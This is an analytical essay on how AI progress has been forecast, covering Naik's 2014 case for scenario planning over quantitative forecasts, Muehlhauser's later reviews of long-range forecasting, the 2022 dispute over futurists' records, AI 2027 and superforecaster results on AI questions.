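In *Claim*, his post of 25 July, Naik compared quantitative forecasting with scenario analysis as ways of thinking about AI. Quantitative forecasters record specific predictions, often with probabilities, and score them later. Scenario planners describe several futures in detail. Some elements are the same in every future, and others, the critical uncertainties, differ. The planners also list early signs of which future is coming, and often look for a plan that works in all of them.

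The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In a book that Naik read, Peter Schwartz writes that Shell's planners in the 1980s looked for ways the price of oil might fall. One was the collapse of the Soviet Union, after which European countries might stop limiting their imports of Soviet fuel. The planners did not consider this very likely, but Shell invested in fewer expensive wells and put more money into technology for extracting oil cheaply, which would pay off whether or not the price fell. Schwartz also co-founded a consultancy that sold scenario planning, so he had a financial interest in making the method look good.

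Naik began by arguing that a forecast of AI has to combine uncertainty about hardware with uncertainty about software. If, over 20 years, computing per dollar improves by a factor of between 10 and 1,000, and better software reduces the computing a task needs by a factor in the same range, the combined improvement is anywhere from 100-fold to a million-fold. Naik thought that considering several scenarios would prepare people for such a range better than extrapolating one trend.

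Forecasters can still use numbers when the range is wide, by spreading probabilities across it, and Naik's own definition of quantitative forecasting includes probabilities. The passage he quoted from Muehlhauser to show how uncertain AI is uses numbers this way, with its 70% limits on confidence. Naik also offered to bet against people who were very sure of their forecasts if he got good odds, and judging odds requires a probability.

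Naik also wrote that phoning experts or sending them an internet survey is "not too useful", because Tetlock had shown that unaided expert judgment has little value, and a precise date from someone who has not thought the question through gives a false sense of precision. He suggested that asking the same experts for detailed scenarios might force them to think about how the issues are connected. This is plausible, but he had no study showing that experts who write scenarios understand the future better. In the 2018 figures, scenarios beat expert opinion by 30% to 16%, but this is weak support because so much of the evidence on expert opinion came from one report.

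Naik also pointed out that scenarios are more common in longer-range forecasting. Energy companies, transport planners, budget analysts and climate scientists all use them. Popularity is poor evidence that a method works, though, and Naik partly conceded this, accepting that people may choose scenarios because they are afraid of being proved wrong or reluctant to give numbers. He replied that forecasters are human, so a method that suits human failings may still be better. In an earlier post, he had written that research on the benefits of scenario planning was very limited and that he saw no rigorous way to demonstrate them. The climate comparison is also imperfect, because climate scientists feed their emissions scenarios into physical models that project temperatures, and AI researchers had no similar models.

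### Fifteen years at a time

Nobody can wait a century to see which scenario or forecast comes true, so Naik proposed writing scenarios in steps of 10 to 15 years. Planners would write scenarios for the first step, then for each of those scenarios write a new set covering the next step, and so on.

With three scenarios per step, there are 3 after the first step, 9 after the second and 27 after the third, which is 30 to 45 years away. Reaching 100 years in 15-year steps takes seven steps, which produce 2,187 scenarios. Naik noted that the number grows exponentially, but thought that some scenarios would merge, because slow progress followed by fast progress can lead to the same place as fast followed by slow.

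Merging paths that lead to the same outcome can greatly reduce the number of scenarios. Suppose each step brings slow, medium or fast progress, worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and only the total matters. After three steps, the 27 possible paths lead to only seven totals, from 0 to 6. But the order can matter too. If the fast progress comes first, safety researchers have less time before AI becomes dangerous, even if the total after 45 years is the same.

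The seven outcomes are also far from equally likely. Only one path leads to a total of 0, and seven lead to a total of 3. If all 27 paths are equally likely, the middle outcome has a 26% chance and the slowest has less than 4%. A planner who treats the outcomes alike will spend too much effort on the extremes. Finding out whether the paths really are equally likely requires a quantitative forecast. Naik had noticed a similar problem in his earlier post, where he wrote that some guides tell planners to choose scenarios of roughly equal probability, which they cannot do without estimating probabilities.

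### Objections

Naik addressed the most obvious objection to scenarios, that nobody can prove them wrong. He replied that a forecast is not rigorous just because it contains a number. He also endorsed Muehlhauser's suggestion that scenarios should come with clear signs that tell people which one they are in. This is a good answer if the signs are specific. "AI writes most new software at large companies by 2025" can be proved wrong, unlike "AI becomes more important in business." A specific sign with a date is also a small quantitative forecast, so the best scenario analysis includes some of the quantitative forecasting that Naik wanted to replace.

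He also admitted that people who write detailed scenarios "may fall into their own make-believe world". Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a scenario depends on five independent developments, each with an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only 33%. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that professional forecasters can judge a more detailed scenario to be more likely. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. Naik thought scenarios were still worth the risk, but gave no evidence for this.

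The post received only two comments, and Naik answered neither. The commenter jbash called the choice between forecasts and scenarios a false one and asked why anyone wouldn't do both. The post partly addresses this objection, since Naik wanted people to record numerical forecasts for the near and medium term and to put only "the bulk of the effort" into scenarios. Although his title presented the methods as rivals, he was arguing about how to divide effort between them. In 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* explicitly recommended scenarios as a complement to forecasting. A commenter on the LessWrong version still thought that extrapolating computing budgets, hardware prices and the known effects of scale gave a stronger baseline than a recent forecasting tournament had.

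jbash also suggested doing neither, since people who go through either exercise may wrongly come to believe that they know what is coming. Naik's post has no reply to this. But MIRI had to spend its budget on something, and any choice between research for the next decade and research for the next century assumes something about timing. Leaving the assumption unwritten only makes it harder to correct.

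The other commenter, Lalartu, proposed a better question: when will computers become better than humans at developing AI? This is more specific than "human-level AI", and progress towards it is easier to measure. It may also matter more, because from that point AI could speed up its own development. Later forecasts, including the scenario *AI 2027*, make that milestone central. It improves both methods, because forecasters can predict its date and scenario writers can use it as an early sign.

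Old scenarios could also be scored. In a discussion of *Scenario analysis*, a LessWrong parody of the method, one commenter defended it by arguing that managers misread or ignore explicit probabilities, so a story can give them a roughly correct picture when a model would give them a precise but wrong one. Someone replied that a serious analysis would check how useful older scenario exercises had been. Kahn, who pioneered the method in the United States, would be a natural place to start. Mullins counted 12 successes among 32 verified forecasts in the 1967 book by Kahn and Wiener. Hit rates are not quite fair to scenarios, because planners expect the real future to mix elements of several. Still, they are most of the evidence available, and they give no reason to prefer scenarios to trends where trends exist.

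The part of Naik's argument that holds up supports using scenarios to decide what to do in different futures and what to watch for. It does not show that scenarios are better than probabilities for judging which future is likely. Nobody had a formal set of AI scenarios to test in 2014, either. The nearest examples Naik could find, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, were mostly about what an AGI would be like once it existed, not about the 10 to 15 years after 2014. Formal scenarios came later, including a set that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote for policymakers.

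### Advice for people who forecast AI

Some of the twelve tips in Naik's closing post of 30 July hold up better than his case for scenarios. He advised forecasters to learn from other fields, and had the rough impression that people who forecast AI seldom did. They usually cited Moore's law and the idea that technology is fundamentally different from the physical world. Naik wanted at least some of them to explain which lessons from other fields apply to AI, which do not, and why. He gave power laws as an example of successful borrowing. They describe mathematically how rare the largest events are, and researchers had long used them for earthquakes and had recently applied them to terrorist attacks.

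He also recommended writing down forecasts with the full reasoning behind them. People can test a model on past data, but it is hard to build the model without being influenced by what they know happened next, so only a forecast recorded in advance is a convincing test. The reasoning matters because a forecaster can be right by luck, and when a forecast is wrong, the predicted date alone does not show which assumption failed.

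Naik suggested that AI forecasters start with simple models and ask experts to look for weaknesses in them. He had learned from social scientists that even fitting a straight line to a series of yearly figures can go wrong. One reason is that each year's figure usually resembles the last, so 20 years of data provide less evidence than 20 independent measurements. His advice fits the early forecasting competitions, but the record of AI computing shows that a simple model's accuracy depends on choosing the right quantity to extrapolate.

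Finally, he advised organisations to collect data early, since figures that are easy to get now may be hard to recover in twenty years. He thought this less urgent for AI because hardware was well documented, Katja Grace had reviewed progress in algorithms for MIRI, and there was little danger of the information disappearing. He did not foresee that companies would stop publishing it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size and the amount of computing used to train it, so outsiders had to estimate both.

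## What was done with the survey, 2014 to 2026

MIRI apparently never cited Naik's series in a report or paper, and the summary he planned for its blog doesn't seem to have appeared. A reader of *Domains of forecasting* had asked for a summary, worried that the posts would "disappear into the abyss of old open threads". Naik replied that he intended to write a concluding post for MIRI's blog, linking to all of them, and to copy it to LessWrong if Muehlhauser agreed. He published his closing post on LessWrong on 30 July.

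By then MIRI was blogging about other subjects. In August it thanked donors for giving more than $400,000 for its research and announced an online reading group for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In September it publicised a talk on decision theory, and in October it released a paper on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. No summary by Naik appeared between mid-August and early November. On the web page where he lists the work, Naik links only to LessWrong for the forecasting project.

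His earlier project on computing power had fared better. MIRI's *The world's distribution of computation (initial findings)* credited Naik with gathering the data and explained why it mattered. For instance, a government that thought AGI was a threat might want to know how much computing it could restrict.

Other LessWrong users made little visible use of the forecasting posts either. Naik brought together the main track records in *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*. The forum's list of links to that post contains five other posts from the series and one comment from June 2015. People may have used the posts without linking to them.

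Muehlhauser stepped down as director in May 2015. Naik believed MIRI would no longer pay for work like his, because it had narrowed its research to mathematics. He said loosely similar work continued at Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, partly with money donors had given to MIRI for that purpose.

### Muehlhauser's research at Open Philanthropy

If the series influenced anyone, it was most likely Muehlhauser, because he had supervised it and later studied long-range forecasting at Open Philanthropy. But his 2019 review doesn't name Naik. He and Naik drew on some of the same studies, though that is weak evidence of influence, because Muehlhauser had been citing Tetlock for years and was the one who first pointed Naik to Armstrong.

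Muehlhauser published his first result, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, in September 2016. He asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their list of 100 likely innovations. He took the grades from Albright's panel, which had judged about 45 of the 100 accurate and given its worst ratings to human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that "a responsible opinion can be found" that each of their 100 innovations was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. They may have meant that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought most of them likely. To find out which, Muehlhauser turned to their second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities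 between 17% and 83%. If they considered everything on the first list likelier than everything on the second, they gave each of the 100 innovations a probability above 83% and were hugely overconfident.

The argument relies on a sharp separation between the two lists, which the authors may not have intended. But even if they gave each innovation only a 65% chance, they expected 20 more successes than they got.

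Muehlhauser did not grade the scenarios that made up most of the book. Kahn and Wiener had said that a "surprise-free" scenario could be the most probable of a thousand and still have a chance of less than one in a hundred, so a mismatch with the world of 2000 would not prove them wrong. Muehlhauser wrote that a rough match would have been a small but surprising point in favour of scenario analysis. This comparison was the most important missing test of Naik's case for scenarios.

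He next commissioned Mullins's 2018 study of long-range forecasts. He chose her team because its earlier work had been unusually transparent, and the team registered its plan in advance. He expected some of the earlier weaknesses to remain, but was disappointed that the finished study also had new ones. The main one was that it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which produced odd verdicts. He still thought the collection of forecasts might be useful to someone who graded them differently.

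### Seven obstacles

In Open Philanthropy's 2019 review, Muehlhauser concluded that it is hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts, for seven reasons:

1. Many forecasts are too vague to judge.
2. Some are precise, but the data needed to check them are missing. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources, which disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.
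3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.
4. There is usually no baseline, so a good record may only mean that the questions were easy.
5. Forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most famous long-range studies ever went back to check the results.
6. Researchers did not assign forecasting methods at random, so they cannot tell whether a method made forecasts better or whether people used it on easier questions.
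7. Old forecasts may differ too much from the ones people want to make today, both in subject and in how the forecasters were trained.

One of his precise examples, from 1972, was "The CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000." It was wrong, since the figure in 2000 was about 370 ppm. A vague one, from 1964, was that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it failed if "high-IQ" means general intelligence.

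Forecasters can partly solve the problem of vague questions by naming a judge in advance. Muehlhauser's example was a question about whether two companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Carl Shulman and one other person were to judge the answer, with three physicists in reserve. Forecasters then have to predict the judges' decision as well as the physics, but the question gets an answer. The same method would suit questions about AGI, which people define in many ways.

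These obstacles most weaken the finding Naik took from the 2012 Tauri Group report, that numerical trends beat opinion. It may still be true, but someone forecasting AI cannot use it to choose a method, because nobody knows how well another method would have done on the same questions. The obstacles also remove some of the support for Naik's low opinion of expert surveys, which he based on Tetlock's political experts. Few of those experts are likely to have practised calibration, and their questions were about things like elections and defence budgets.

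Muehlhauser also found that the experts' accuracy had fallen less by the fifth year than the claim had led him to assume. In the Good Judgment Project, accuracy a year before a question closed depended heavily on who was forecasting. Ordinary volunteers were close to chance, while the project's best performers, known as *superforecasters*, were well above it and roughly as accurate as they were four months before closing.

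The review barely weakens Naik's findings on business series and economists' surveys, because those forecasts were precise numbers that researchers could compare with known results and simple baselines, and most looked no more than a few years ahead. The review strengthens the case for Naik's advice to write forecasts down with their reasoning, since forecasters can avoid vague wording and missing probabilities from the start. Open Philanthropy decided to keep making long-range forecasts with numbers so that it might eventually have its own track record.

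### The 2022 dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had argued that this could be the most important century in history because of AI. A common reply was that people who make such predictions are always wrong. He therefore paid Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb judged 44% of Asimov's predictions correct, 47% of Clarke's and 24% of Heinlein's, excluding ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky titled his June 2022 post *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

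Three months later the programmer Dan Luu published his own grades for well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list. All of them had poor records. Luu scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon, the best of those he could score, at 10%. To find people with good records, he had to add some from memory, which he admitted could introduce bias.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Karnofsky and Luu graded different people and asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether the record was so bad that nobody should take long-range predictions seriously, and 45% is fine for that purpose. Luu was looking for methods that work, which required a much better record. Neither had a baseline. A score of 45% could be very good or very bad depending on how startling the predictions were, so the percentages alone can't settle who was right.

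The grading was also in dispute. Luu distrusted one evaluation because it combined the verdicts of LessWrong readers, and popular comments on such forums are often plainly wrong. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, objected that the graders were not a random sample of the people who write popular comments. That is a fair answer to Luu's argument, though it doesn't show that the graders were good. The reply also called it a mistake to defer to such aggregate scores at all, and reading the individual predictions is probably better when there are only a few dozen.

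### Scenarios with dates attached

People who forecast AI took up scenarios after 2014, though there is no sign that they got the idea from Naik. Corin Katzke's February 2024 essay for Convergence Analysis, which argues for scenario planning, does not mention Naik in its body. Katzke started from the poor state of forecasting. AI experts' survey answers differed widely and changed with the wording of the question. Forecasters like to begin with how often similar events have happened, but there are no earlier cases of advanced AI to count.

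Katzke also ran into the problem, raised by Naik's branching scenarios, that there are soon too many scenarios to consider. One study that Convergence Analysis reviews had five uncertainties and 486 possible combinations. Another, by Kilian and colleagues, had 14 uncertainties and 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian's group needed forecasts to decide which scenarios to write, so they asked experts how likely the various possibilities were and used a computer to reduce the combinations to four representative scenarios. Katzke pointed out that these four are only as informative about the future as the experts' forecasts.

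In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario. It presents its forecasts as a story about a fictional AI company, told a few months at a time, in which AI takes over the company's programming in early 2027 and then its research. The story has two endings, one in which the companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. The reasoning behind the dates is in separate forecasts. Naik had suggested steps of 10 to 15 years, but most of *AI 2027* takes place in less than three.

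Kokotajlo had some credibility as a scenario writer. According to *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI*, his 2021 story *What 2026 looks like* got many important developments right, including the spread of chatbots and models that reason step by step. But people remember that scenario because it was accurate, and nobody has collected the other AI scenarios of 2021 to check how accurate they were. Shulman had made the same complaint about Sinick's historical cases in 2013.

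*AI 2027* gives dates, so people can check its predictions. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025 a new model put the full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress a lot. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

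Their main reason was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is more direct evidence than Muehlhauser or Naik had, but it is only one estimate. The forecasts have also shifted by years within twelve months, which is a reason for caution about the latest one, whether it moved earlier or later.

### How superforecasters did on AI

Naik admired the Good Judgment Project, and AI forecasters have since relied heavily on its best performers. Sempere (2023) warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the most useful test. In 2022 it brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers to humanity, and paid them to forecast and to persuade one another.

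The superforecasters and AI experts didn't persuade one another. After months of debate, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the Convergence Analysis essay saw little sign that either group knew much about the subject, and suspected that many of the changes of mind had been "the blind leading the blind".

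Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have answers. In 2025 the institute reported on four tests of AI ability, including mathematics problems and questions about long texts. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One question was when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

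Both groups therefore expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-range questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and disease. Four related questions are a small sample, and one general mistake about the speed of AI could account for all four misses. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that people who beat others at forecasting politics will also do so on AI.

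Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, did only somewhat better. An analysis of its 2019 AI tournament found that the forecasts "narrowly" beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic's earlier analysis of a different set of AI questions was more positive. The average penalty under the quadratic rule for the site's yes-or-no AI questions was 0.207, about a sixth lower than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%.

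### Current dates and the 2013 limits

The forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo's group does, gave his dates in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), and its medians are conditional on the milestone being reached this century.

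| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Panel of superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Panel of experts | Same as above | Median 2050 |

Muehlhauser's 2013 limits allowed no more than 70% confidence that human-level AI would arrive before 2043, and no more than 70% that it would arrive after 2113. The panel's medians fall after 2043, so they are within the earlier limit. Erdil's forecast is too, unless he puts another 20% between 2040 and 2043. At least some AI Futures Project authors have almost certainly exceeded that limit, because someone who gives 65% before 2028 needs to add only five percentage points for the next 15 years to reach 70%. The panel's answers cannot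 be compared with the later limit because they exclude the possibility that AI arrives after this century.

Muehlhauser's 2013 limit described how much confidence the evidence of that year could justify. There is now far more evidence, some of it from AI systems that do research, so passing the limit today does not make it a mistake then. The milestones in the table are all still in the future, so a forecast of 2027 does not show that the people who expected AI early were right. Until one of the milestones arrives or its date passes, the forecasts can only be compared with one another.
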